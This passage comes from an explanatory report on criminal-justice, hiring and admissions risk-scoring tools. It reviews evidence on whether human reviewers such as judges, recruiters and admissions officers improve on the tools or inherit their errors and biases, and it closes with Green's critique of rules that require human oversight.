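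Scores were also wrong because two facts about each person were missing. The original formula included whether a person had an immigrant background. The probation service left this out to avoid discrimination but did not fit a new formula. Instead, it gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for immigrants, which was the share of immigrants among the prisoners in the original data. It also treated everyone as having no severe mental illness, so people with conditions such as psychosis got scores that were too low.

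The inspectorate ran possible combinations of answers through the formula with and without the faults. The results for the risk category were:

| Category that OxRec gave | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

These shares come from simulated cases, not real people. If real cases followed the same pattern, OxRec would have put about 9,000 of them a year in the wrong category for general reoffending. "Correct" means only that the category matched the intended formula, which had its own problems.

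That formula came from data on Swedish prisoners between 2001 and 2009, and the Dutch applied it to suspects and people who had never been in prison. Eleven of the 13 facts had different definitions in the two countries. For example, Sweden counted only paid work as having a job, while the Dutch also counted volunteering and caring for one's children. A test on Dutch cases before the launch showed that the estimates were too high, so the developers lowered them all by the same adjustment. In that test, the tool was also worse at telling reoffenders from others than it had been in Sweden, scoring 0.68 instead of 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

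The faults lasted a long time even though the formula and its weights were public and anyone with access to the code could have compared 0.512 with 0.571. The inspectorate found no adequate software tests, no regular checks of the tool's accuracy and no single person or body in charge of it. A programmer could have exposed the swap by checking the tool's result for one prisoner against a hand calculation based on the published paper.

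The officers' final judgment matched OxRec's in 78% of cases, so they treated the scores as advice rather than simply approving them, although the pressure to agree was considerable. The software displayed the score just before asking for the officer's own judgment. A training podcast told officers that their unaided judgment was as reliable as tossing a coin. It also advised that if the tool rated someone low and the officer thought the risk was medium, the officer could check whether the percentage was only a point or two short of medium and adjust their own judgment accordingly. The inspectorate took this as encouragement to adopt the tool's result. Some of the five officers it interviewed said that the tool saved them thinking and could settle a doubtful case.

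The other 22% amounts to more than 9,000 disagreements a year. Officers had to give reasons for each, but a disagreement changed only the case at hand. Sorting the disagreements by whether the person was in prison might have shown that officers raised the risk for prisoners and lowered it for others, the pattern the swapped formulas would produce. Nobody knows whether officers disagreed in the cases that OxRec got wrong.

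The one public warning, from the law professor Gijs van Dijck in 2020, was about a different problem. He argued that a score for the person's neighborhood could be a proxy for ethnicity. The probation service replied that this score changed the estimate by only 0 to 2% on average. The inspectorate sees that small effect as a reason against using the score, because it probably doesn't improve the predictions enough to justify the risk of discrimination. In the five years since the warning, the service had taken no steps to measure or reduce that risk.

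The inspectorate reported its first findings in mid-2025. The service corrected the swap that autumn and stopped using OxRec on February 12, 2026, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the justice ministry's response. Officers now have colleagues check their advice. The service wants to bring back a repaired version because it values the tool's consistency.

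One member of parliament asked how many violent offenders had been released early because of the faults. The state secretary answered that this cannot be established, because the advice always rested on human judgment, which cannot be reconstructed afterward (van Bruggen (2026), in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*). That is probably true, partly because officers did not record their own estimates before seeing the score. If they had, the service could now see which officers changed their minds because of it.

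### Kentucky's automatic releases

Kentucky's automatic release program frees some defendants charged with low-level offenses soon after arrest, without money bail or waiting for a judge. These releases have no review, as defined here. The economist Alex Albright found in *No Money Bail, No Problems?* that the program increased releases before trial. More defendants missed court dates, but rearrests did not clearly rise.

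The missed court dates delay cases and can lead to a warrant for the defendant. Whether the program is worthwhile depends on how much these harms matter compared with the days in jail it prevents. The result also applies only to low-level cases and provides little evidence about what would happen if a state released people charged with serious violence in the same way.

Kentucky and Louisiana differ most in what happens to people who don't qualify. Kentucky sends them before a judge, as it would have without the program, so a mistake against a defendant can be corrected within days. Louisiana gives them no hearing, and even those who qualify still have to persuade every member of a panel. Alexander's family fears that he won't live to the end of his sentence.

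Wrongful releases are also easier to detect than wrongful detentions. If Kentucky releases the wrong person, a missed hearing or a new arrest goes on record, and Albright used these records to measure the program's harms. A prisoner who would have stayed out of trouble if released cannot show it while in prison. Allen could prove himself only because a board overrode his rating. Louisiana can still track people with moderate ratings after they serve their full sentences, but by then they are older and it is too late to parole them.

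A lenient risk score can still harm someone. In Spain, a low VioGén rating means fewer restrictions on the man and less protection for the woman, who suffers if the rating is wrong. A scoring system should therefore be judged by whether the person harmed by a mistake can still get someone to look at the case. That means checking the low ratings in Spain and the moderate and high ones in Louisiana.

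Louisiana could have dealt with any backlog of petitions without abolishing those hearings. The board could have heard prisoners with low risk ratings first, or kept the old rule that let them out on two votes. Either would have saved time for the cases McMath said he wanted to prioritize, and Alexander would have waited longer for his hearing instead of losing it.

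## Whether people decide better than the tools

The case for human review depends on people making better decisions than the software. A few well-chosen examples can support either side. A recruiter who phoned Maria Novak would have learned the reason for her employment gap, and Louisiana's parole board was apparently right to release Alonzo Allen despite his moderate rating. But people also make terrible decisions that a formula would have avoided.

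Studies that compare thousands of decisions give mixed results on whether people decide better than the tools. In one large US city, most judges who overrode a risk score made worse decisions than if they had followed it. In a Wisconsin court, automatically following the score would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's own decisions did.

### Two views of human judgment

Solove and Matsumi think it is a mistake to treat a machine as a more accurate human, because the two decide so differently. They give the example of college admissions, where the most consistent method would be to look only at grades and test scores, but a college may also want to balance its class and make exceptions for applicants with unusual experiences. People can do this, and they can act out of compassion.

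Solove and Matsumi also see some value in inconsistency. An applicant rejected by a recruiter who distrusts employment gaps can apply to a company with a different recruiter, but if every company uses the same software, the gap lowers her score everywhere.

Kleinberg and colleagues, a team of economists and computer scientists, see inconsistency mainly as a source of mistakes. If two judges treat the same defendant differently, at least one is probably misjudging the risk or applying a different standard.

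*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes the disagreement in terms of information. A judge has the same record as the tool, plus facts missing from it, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo. But the judge is also exposed to things that predict little or nothing, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's own tiredness. The judge predicts better than the tool only if the extra facts help more than the distractions hurt.

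People may also weigh less context than they think. The review describes an experiment by Dhami and Ayton in which a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of 75.5% of the participating judges. But neither this evidence nor a score that estimates someone's risk of reoffending can settle the moral question of how much that risk should count in a sentence.

### The outcomes nobody sees

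To compare a judge with a tool, researchers need to know which defendants would have got into trouble if released. Court records show this only for defendants a judge released, a limitation known as the selective labels problem.

Suppose a judge jails 20 of 100 defendants, and a tool would also have jailed 20, but only 10 of them are the same people. The judge released the 10 defendants whom only the tool would have jailed, so the records show how they behaved. The records can't show how the 10 whom only the judge jailed would have behaved if released. The tool probably made the better choices if those 10 would all have behaved well, and the judge probably did if they would all have committed crimes.

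Comparisons between judges and tools can be almost meaningless because we don't know how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges. They first assumed that none of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved, then that all of them would have. The share of judges who did worse than the tool ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumption.

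A better comparison is possible in courts that assign cases at random, because lenient and strict judges there get similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose behavior is on record, and remove the 20 that the tool rates riskiest, as if it had jailed them. That leaves 70 people to compare with the strict judge's 70. If 14 of the strict judge's group got into trouble and only 10 of the tool's, the tool was better at choosing whom to jail. The method can't cover the 10 people the lenient judge jailed, so researchers still have to make assumptions about them.

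Employers have the same problem. Maria's company, for example, will never learn whether she would have stayed a year. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, a study of résumé screening, Cowgill (2020) argues that inconsistency among recruiters helps. If some recruiters hired people with long employment gaps and others didn't, the company has records of how those hires performed, and a model can learn from them that the gap doesn't matter. If every recruiter turned such applicants down, the model has no data to correct the old bias and may make it worse.

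### The New York simulation

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm, using bail cases from New York. They trained a model to predict misconduct before trial, mainly failure to appear in court. They used the differences between lenient and strict judges to simulate what would have happened if the model had made the bail decisions. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried several assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved if released.

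In the simulation, the model could have reduced misconduct by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in misconduct. It could do this while reducing racial disparities.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges were most likely to make the mistake of releasing high-risk people when the current charge was minor, and they treated low-risk people as dangerous when it was serious. The additional people that stricter judges jailed came from every level of risk, not just the highest.

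Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict what the judges would decide, rather than what defendants would do. Following this model's predictions would have reduced crime more than following the judges' actual decisions. The likely reason is that the model applied the judges' usual reasoning consistently. This is good evidence that at least some of the judges' inconsistency was error rather than a careful response to context.

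The size of the gains is less certain, because no court released or jailed anyone on the model's advice. Rambachan later reanalyzed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report his estimate that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing the judges' decisions where they made such mistakes gave better results than leaving every decision to them. But whether replacing all of their decisions was an improvement depended on how one weighed jailing fewer people against preventing misconduct.

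### Judges who override a score

Kleinberg and colleagues compared a model with judges who worked without it, while Angelova and colleagues asked whether judges improve on a score they have already seen. The second study's data cover 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The local tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest, and recommended release or detention.

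Judges departed from the tool's recommendation in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

A judge might override the tool because she prefers to release more people, which is not a mistake. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. They could not observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so they used the pattern across lenient and strict judges to estimate the misconduct if a judge had released everyone below a given score.

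On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct (a missed court date or new arrest) by 2.4 percentage points compared with the tool's, or roughly 750 additional cases over the whole period. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% could have done better by choosing at random whom to override.

The other 10%, or about six judges, did better than the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors the tool used. Their advantage seems to have come from the rest of the file:

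- The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They gave too little weight to warnings from pretrial staff, such as a possible threat to a victim.
- They were more likely to require money bail. The more accurate judges more often ordered treatment for addiction or counseling.
- After a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk people. This did not reduce misconduct.
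- In a survey, they ranked demographic factors such as race as far more important than the accurate judges did. The accurate judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money.

The accurate judges were similar to the others in experience and political affiliation, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the six best reliably, so a court could not let only those six overrule the tool.

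These results are strong evidence against the idea that any human review is better than none. They are weaker evidence against Solove and Matsumi's view, because the judges hardly met the defendants. The judges generally decided from a written report and then announced the decision by video, in a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. They typically asked no questions, and the prosecutor was almost never there. A parole board like the one that released Allen has much more information, so it might do better or worse than these judges.

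### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the tool that gave Lamonte Mims too few points, was also tested in the first randomized field trial of such a score in court. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes interim data from the trial, covering 1,891 cases in Dane County. The judge received the PSA's scores and recommendation only in randomly selected cases. In every case, the judge either released the defendant on a signature, with no deposit, or required cash bail.

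| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge required cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Judge and PSA agreed | 70% | 76% |

The judge agreed with the PSA somewhat more often after seeing it, but required cash bail about as often as before.

Random assignment also solves part of the selective labels problem. Suppose it creates two groups of 1,000 defendants, with about the same number in each who would behave well if released on a signature. The judge releases 610 people who behave well in the group with the score and 600 in the group without it. Nobody knows how many people who would have behaved well had to post bail, but there must be about 10 fewer in the group with the score. Researchers can therefore measure how much the score changed the number of mistakes without knowing the total.

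Ben-Michael and colleagues found that using the Public Safety Assessment did not significantly change how many mistakes the judge made. The judge also did not seem to get better at deciding when to override it.

They also estimated what would have happened if the court had always followed the PSA. No group in the trial was handled that way, so they could only calculate a range of possible results. Even so, the PSA alone would clearly have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it. The number of wrongful releases generally did not differ significantly.

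Whether that makes the judge better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For new violent crime, the judge was the better choice even if one wrongful release was as bad as almost three unnecessary bail orders. For missed court dates, the evidence favored the judge only if an unnecessary bail order was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. The researchers weighted one mistake against the other at values from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the evidence clearly favored the PSA alone.

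This result need not conflict with the one from the mid-Atlantic city, because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested how well the tool ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations as they stood, including a cut-off that led it to recommend cash bail much more often than the judge imposed it. A tool can rank people well and still have a cut-off that is too strict. A court with such a tool should change the cut-off before concluding that judges predict better.

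The team also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It was also harsher than the judge, choosing cash bail unnecessarily more often. The test used a single prompt and a model that newer ones have since surpassed, so it is weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

### What recommendations change in Kentucky and Virginia

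A recommendation can also change a decision without giving the judge any new information. Kentucky releases some defendants automatically, but in other cases a judge sets bail. Albright compared cases in which these judges received an algorithmic recommendation with cases in which they did not. For defendants near the cut-off, a lenient recommendation made lenient bail 30% to 40% more common, even when the predicted risk was the same (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*, Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis).

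Albright suggests that the recommendation protects judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, she can point out that the official guidance supported release. This protection may not make her decisions any more accurate. It might appeal to a court that wants fewer people in jail, but not to a defendant hoping for an independent review.

Virginia introduced a tool in 2003 to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from prison. Stevenson and Doleac studied how judges used it at sentencing, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize the results. In a simulation, always following the tool would have led to shorter sentences and less imprisonment, with slightly more reoffending. To estimate that reoffending, Stevenson and Doleac assumed that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score, which is a weaker method than comparing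 lenient and strict judges. If judges imprisoned people partly because of dangers the score left out, reoffending would have increased by more than the simulation estimated.

Judges often departed from the tool's recommendations, which influenced them less over time. Age, marital status, employment and race helped predict when they would depart. Judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than the tool's advice would suggest, which may reflect bias. Departures linked to age are harder to classify. A judge who spares a 19-year-old from prison may be underestimating a high risk of reoffending, or may know the risk and think a young person deserves another chance. Researchers who measured only reoffending would count both as the same mistake.

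Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most a modest effect on bail and sentencing decisions. They cite a review of 22 studies in which courts that adopted the tools had somewhat less imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

### AI interviews with human hiring decisions

The largest hiring experiment tested who should interview applicants, not who should decide whom to hire. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, the company received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two.

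Human recruiters made every hiring decision after reviewing the interview and the applicant's scores on a language and analytical test. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was not human.

Of the applicants assigned to the AI interviewer, 9.73% received a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a person, or about 10 more offers per 1,000 applicants. Applicants in the AI group were also 17% more likely to be hired and still in the job a month later, although the company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. The additional hires don't seem to have been weaker, since people who accepted an offer after an AI interview were slightly more likely to last the month. The 2026 version of Jabarian and Henkel's paper also reports that the productivity of hired workers did not fall.

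The AI's interviews covered more topics on average than those by human interviewers, and fewer of its applicants reported gender discrimination (3.3% against 6.0%). When applicants had a choice, 78% chose the AI. But 5% of the people assigned to it ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and it had technical problems in 7% of cases.

Part of the improvement may have come from separating interviewing from scoring. Recruiters who interviewed applicants scored their own interviews, while those in the AI group scored interviews they had not conducted. An employer could also separate the two jobs by having one recruiter interview and another decide, but the experiment did not test that. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended.

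The experiment is therefore good evidence that software can collect information for a human decision, at least for this kind of job. It doesn't support rejecting people without review, as Maria's employer did. The company in the experiment screened out some applicants before assigning interviews, and the results can't show whether it was right to do so.

The evidence on hiring resembles the bail results. A study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, cited by Angelova and colleagues, found that managers who often overrode a hiring test's recommendations made worse hires. As with the judges, this is an average, and some managers may know something useful that the test leaves out.

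### What a right price would be

A bail prediction is right or wrong depending on what the defendant does, but no later event can show whether $6,600 or $8,400 was the right price for a tutoring package, because a sale shows only that the family was willing to pay.

Solove and Matsumi make a similar point about punishment. A verdict can be correct, because the person either committed the crime or didn't, but the right length for a sentence depends on what one thinks punishment is for. The right price likewise depends on what the seller is trying to do:

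- If prices should follow costs, a reviewer can compare The Princeton Review's regional prices with what it paid tutors in each region.
- If aid should follow need, a reviewer can check whether students with similar family finances received similar grants.
- If the goal is revenue, the right offer is the one that brings in the most money, and a college can test this by trying different offers on similar students.

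A model is likely to do best at maximizing revenue, because that requires predicting how thousands of people will respond to a price. A person may be better at judging need. For example, an aid officer who reads a letter about a parent's recent job loss can correct last year's income figure, while a model that relies on that figure would need someone to enter the change.

The larger grant for Student B in the earlier example was correct if the goal was revenue. A reviewer who thinks the poorer student should get more aid would override it, and the college would lose money. The college can't say whether that override was a mistake until it decides whether to judge grants by revenue or by need.

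Loans are partly different because a lender can check whether its borrowers repaid. But the selective labels problem arises again, because the lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Even a perfect prediction of default would not determine how much extra interest a risky borrower should pay.

### Reasons, a hearing and someone to answer for the decision

Accuracy studies measure outcomes, so they omit other things a person may want from a decision, such as a reason they can check and dispute. Glenn Rodríguez needed to know which answer had raised his COMPAS score, and knowing that the tool was right about most prisoners would not have helped him. People don't necessarily give better reasons than software, since a recruiter may reject someone on a hunch and explain it badly.

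People may also want a hearing, where they can add facts missing from the file. This can improve accuracy, but it also matters to people who lose, because they at least know that the decision-maker heard their side. Having a human decision-maker doesn't guarantee a hearing, though. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually decided before the defendant had said anything.

Finally, people may want the decision made by someone who can be held accountable for it, by being questioned about their motives or removed from office. But Albright's results suggest that a recommendation can let a judge shift some of the responsibility to the tool, even though the judge still signs the order.

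Electoral pressure did not make judges more accurate either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, judges seeking another term were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct hardly changed, and soon after the election the judges went back to releasing people as before.

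## Whether reviewers catch a tool's mistakes

A reviewer can improve on a tool without predicting better in every case, by noticing the cases it gets wrong and leaving the rest alone. In experiments, people have mostly been bad at this when wrong outputs looked as plausible as right ones and they had no information the tool lacked. They seem to do better when other information contradicts the tool's score.

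A reviewer can also change correct outputs to wrong ones. Suppose a tool gets 10 of every 100 cases wrong, and a reviewer corrects half of those mistakes. If the reviewer also wrongly overrides 6 of the 90 correct outputs, there will be 11 mistakes after review instead of 10.

### Why people accept a wrong output

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two forms of automation bias. A commission error means following wrong advice that other evidence contradicts. The judge who released Lamonte Mims may have made one, if the criminal record in front of her showed the jail stay that his score left out. An omission error means failing to act because the system gave no alert. A recruiter who opens only the files graded "good" makes one whenever the software grades a strong applicant "low". Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate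 it, and people still show it when explicitly told to verify the system's output.

A score can also influence a reviewer who disagrees with it, an effect called anchoring. Suppose a recruiter would have put Maria Novak's chance of staying a year at 55% without seeing the software's estimate of 27%. After seeing it, the recruiter might raise it only to 38% to account for her experience. The cut-off is 40%, so the recruiter still rejects her, despite believing that the software's estimate was too low.

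*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* raises this concern about RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Staff see the computed rating first, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it, without ever recording a judgment of their own. They agree with RisCanvi 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its predictions of reoffending are correct. As with VioGén, the agreement rate alone doesn't show that staff approve wrong warnings, because they could be agreeing mostly with low ratings.

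Lack of time makes both problems worse, but extra time helps only if the reviewer can look up information the tool didn't have. A reviewer with the same facts as the tool has to make better predictions from them than the tool does. Green points out that agencies often adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Explaining how the tool reached its recommendation may not help either. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and one in which people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting its errors.

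Fear of blame can also discourage overrides. If the recruiter invites Maria despite her score of 27 and she quits after two months, the company has a record that the recruiter overrode the tool. A wrong rejection never comes to light, so agreeing with the tool is safer for the recruiter, whatever the file contains. Albright's findings on Kentucky judges fit this explanation, though it is hard to separate fear of blame from trust in the tool.

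### Pretrial predictions with and without a score

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen asked people to read about criminal defendants and predict how risky it would be to release them before trial. Some participants also saw the prediction of a risk assessment tool trained on US Justice Department data. The researchers paid participants for accuracy and asked them to judge their own performance and the tool's.

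The advice could make people's predictions more accurate, but when they departed from it, they were usually wrong to do so. They also used the advice in racially biased ways. In a second experiment, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen added loan decisions and tried several ways of presenting the tool's output. Some of these improved performance, but none enabled participants to judge how accurate the predictions were.

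A risk score can change how much weight people give to a risk, as well as how large they think it is. A judge deciding on release has to weigh the risk of a new crime against the harm of jailing someone who hasn't been convicted. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020), Green and Chen found that people who saw a score gave more weight to risk. Government Technology reports that this widened the gap between decisions about Black and white defendants, and that participants didn't seem to notice the shift in their thinking. If so, asking reviewers is a poor way to find out whether a score influenced them.

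The first two experiments recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and their answers did not affect real defendants. But Green cites similar results for judges and law students making simulated decisions, so the shift toward risk is probably not limited to amateurs.

### Students who could change a forecast

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether people intervene when a recommendation is badly wrong. Their 292 participants, mostly students at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, predicted how US high school students had ranked on a national math test. Each participant saw 20 short profiles, which gave facts such as a student's favorite subject and family background, along with a recommended answer for each. The recommendations came from either a statistical model or another person, and those from the two sources were almost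 always within 2 percentiles of each other.

The researchers required 108 participants to submit the recommendation as it was and let the other 184 change it. A quarter of the recommendations were off by at least 26 percentiles. Participants who could make changes altered 60% of these recommendations and 64% of the rest. Their changes averaged 9.6 percentiles when the error was large and 11.3 when it was smaller. Final predictions were off by an average of 18.0 percentiles when participants could make changes and 17.4 when they couldn't. Participants who could make changes were nevertheless more confident in their answers.

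The loss of accuracy was small, and participants had almost no way to spot a large error. They had the same nine facts as the model, lived in another country and never learned whether their earlier answers were right. In this task, a large error mostly means that a student did much better or worse than the profile suggested. Participants also failed to spot large errors in another person's recommendations, so trust in machines can't be the whole explanation. The experiment is good evidence that people can't detect a mistake when they have no sign of it, but not that they would ignore a sign if they had one.

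### Biased recommendations for a job interview

*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organizations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. It also describes an experiment, reported in *No Thoughts Just AI*, that tested whether human review would remove a tool's racial bias. Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited people online and analyzed 1,526 hiring rounds by 528 participants.

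In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all equally qualified. The fifth plainly lacked the qualifications. Since participants had to pick three, anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favor one group. The researchers wrote the "AI" recommendations themselves so that they could control the bias, and based the moderate level on tests of real language models. The results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager, were:

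| Recommendations | How often they favored white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% |
| No white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and removed only about a tenth of the severe bias. Participants with hiring experience did no better. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices substantially in some conditions. Taking a test of unconscious associations first seemed to shift choices by about 13 percentage points toward candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but no individual comparison was statistically significant.

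The moderate bias was nearly impossible to see, because each participant saw only three lists with recommendations, and one list with two white names on it doesn't prove bias. A recruiter who processes hundreds of lists could notice a pattern, but only by keeping count. The candidates were also equally good, so participants who followed the recommendation didn't end up with worse candidates. The experiment is therefore a strong test of whether reviewers pass on a tool's bias in close cases, but a weak test of whether they would reject a better candidate on a tool's advice.

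### Professionals with a fair or an unfair tool

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a similar test with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The "applicants" were 528 other people who had done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, chose whom to hire or lend to, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well.

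About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third had a "fair" tool that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that strongly favored men and somewhat favored Germans. The researchers told people with the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no measurable difference. Professionals were as likely to follow the generic tool as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very much. Even when the tool gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the tool.

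This weak influence still changed who got chosen. Professionals without a tool favored women. Those with the fair tool favored neither sex, and those with the generic tool favored men. The fair tool did not reduce bias by nationality.

The Commission's summaries accurately describe different parts of this result. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that overseers largely ignored the advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasized that they followed fair and unfair tools equally. A reviewer who mostly ignores a tool but can't tell good advice from bad loses much of the benefit of a good tool and still passes on some of the harm of a bad one.

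Thirteen of the professionals also took part in interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They wanted more guidance on when to override a tool and complained that they never found out whether a decision had been right.

### Two scores for the same college applicant

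The experiments so far used invented decisions, but Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied real ones at a highly selective US university in its 2022 admissions cycle. They built two models to predict an applicant's chance of admission, one trained on a single earlier year and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate, but on a scale from 1 to 10 they gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

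The applicant was the same whichever score officers saw, so the comparison isolates the effect of an arbitrary choice between two models. Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, officers admitted about 4.4% when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The experiment rules out an average effect of more than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so one extra point would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The result is evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't prove that the choice of model made no difference.

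The results also vary erratically with the size of the disagreement. When the two scores were three points apart, officers admitted about 4.0% of applicants with the higher score showing and 1.6% with the lower one. When the scores were five points apart, the pattern reversed, and officers admitted 0.4% with the higher score showing and 4.7% with the lower one. The paper prints some of these differences with the wrong sign, which makes the three-point result look less consistent than it is. The five-point result depends on about a dozen admissions, and with this many comparisons some differences will look large by chance. The overall average is more reliable, though it could hide effects that cancel out.

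Lee and colleagues do not conclude that the officers were correcting the models. Officers may have ignored the scores, or they may have relied on them while disregarding small differences. Neither score was known to be wrong, so the study did not test whether officers catch mistakes. The university also used the score only as a rough signal of which files deserved attention, and no cut-off depended on it. Officers had recommendation letters, which the models lacked. These conditions favored human review, so the result may not apply to a recruiter who sees a score and a "confirm" button.

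### Why the findings conflict

Wilson and colleagues found that people copied a biased tool's recommendations almost perfectly, while Gaudeul and colleagues found that people barely followed a biased tool. Participants in Gaudeul's study had more to base their decisions on besides the recommendation, which may explain the difference. The candidates in Wilson's study were equally qualified, so participants could use the recommendation to choose between them. In Gaudeul's study, the candidates differed in education, income and interview score, and the professionals had written down which traits they valued before they saw any advice.

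Expertise is a less convincing explanation. The admissions officers were experts, but so were the hiring professionals who followed fair and unfair tools equally. Hiring experience also made no difference in Wilson's experiment. High stakes don't guarantee good review either, since most of the mid-Atlantic judges who overrode a risk score in real cases did worse than the score.

Whether reviewers can see the error probably matters more. Nothing in a student's profile showed Sele and Chugunova's participants that a forecast was 30 percentiles off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied workers who used a risk score to help screen calls to a child welfare hotline. The workers were less likely to follow the score when it misstated the risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. These workers, by contrast, could compare the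 score with the caller's account, which may be how they recognized the errors.

No study varied stakes, expertise and visibility separately, so this explanation is plausible but untested. The studies also measured different things, and a reviewer who is hard to sway, as the admissions officers apparently were, can still be bad at finding errors.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stress that a person keeps discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches depend on oversight that most of the research suggests people can't provide.

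Green argues that such rules can do harm as well as fail. An agency might never get permission to let an inaccurate or biased tool decide by itself. Adding a reviewer makes the tool seem safe, so the agency may use it, although it makes the same errors as before. If officials trust a tool so little that they expect staff to override it often, Green thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

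One of Green's main examples is the Loomis ruling, which lets judges consider a COMPAS score only if other reasons independently support the sentence. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and this rule doesn't allow it to change any, so judges have no reason to use it.

The other harm is that blame moves from the people who chose the tool to the people who operate it. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm for job seekers, then called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a false face recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators, who had done sloppy work but hadn't decided to buy the system.

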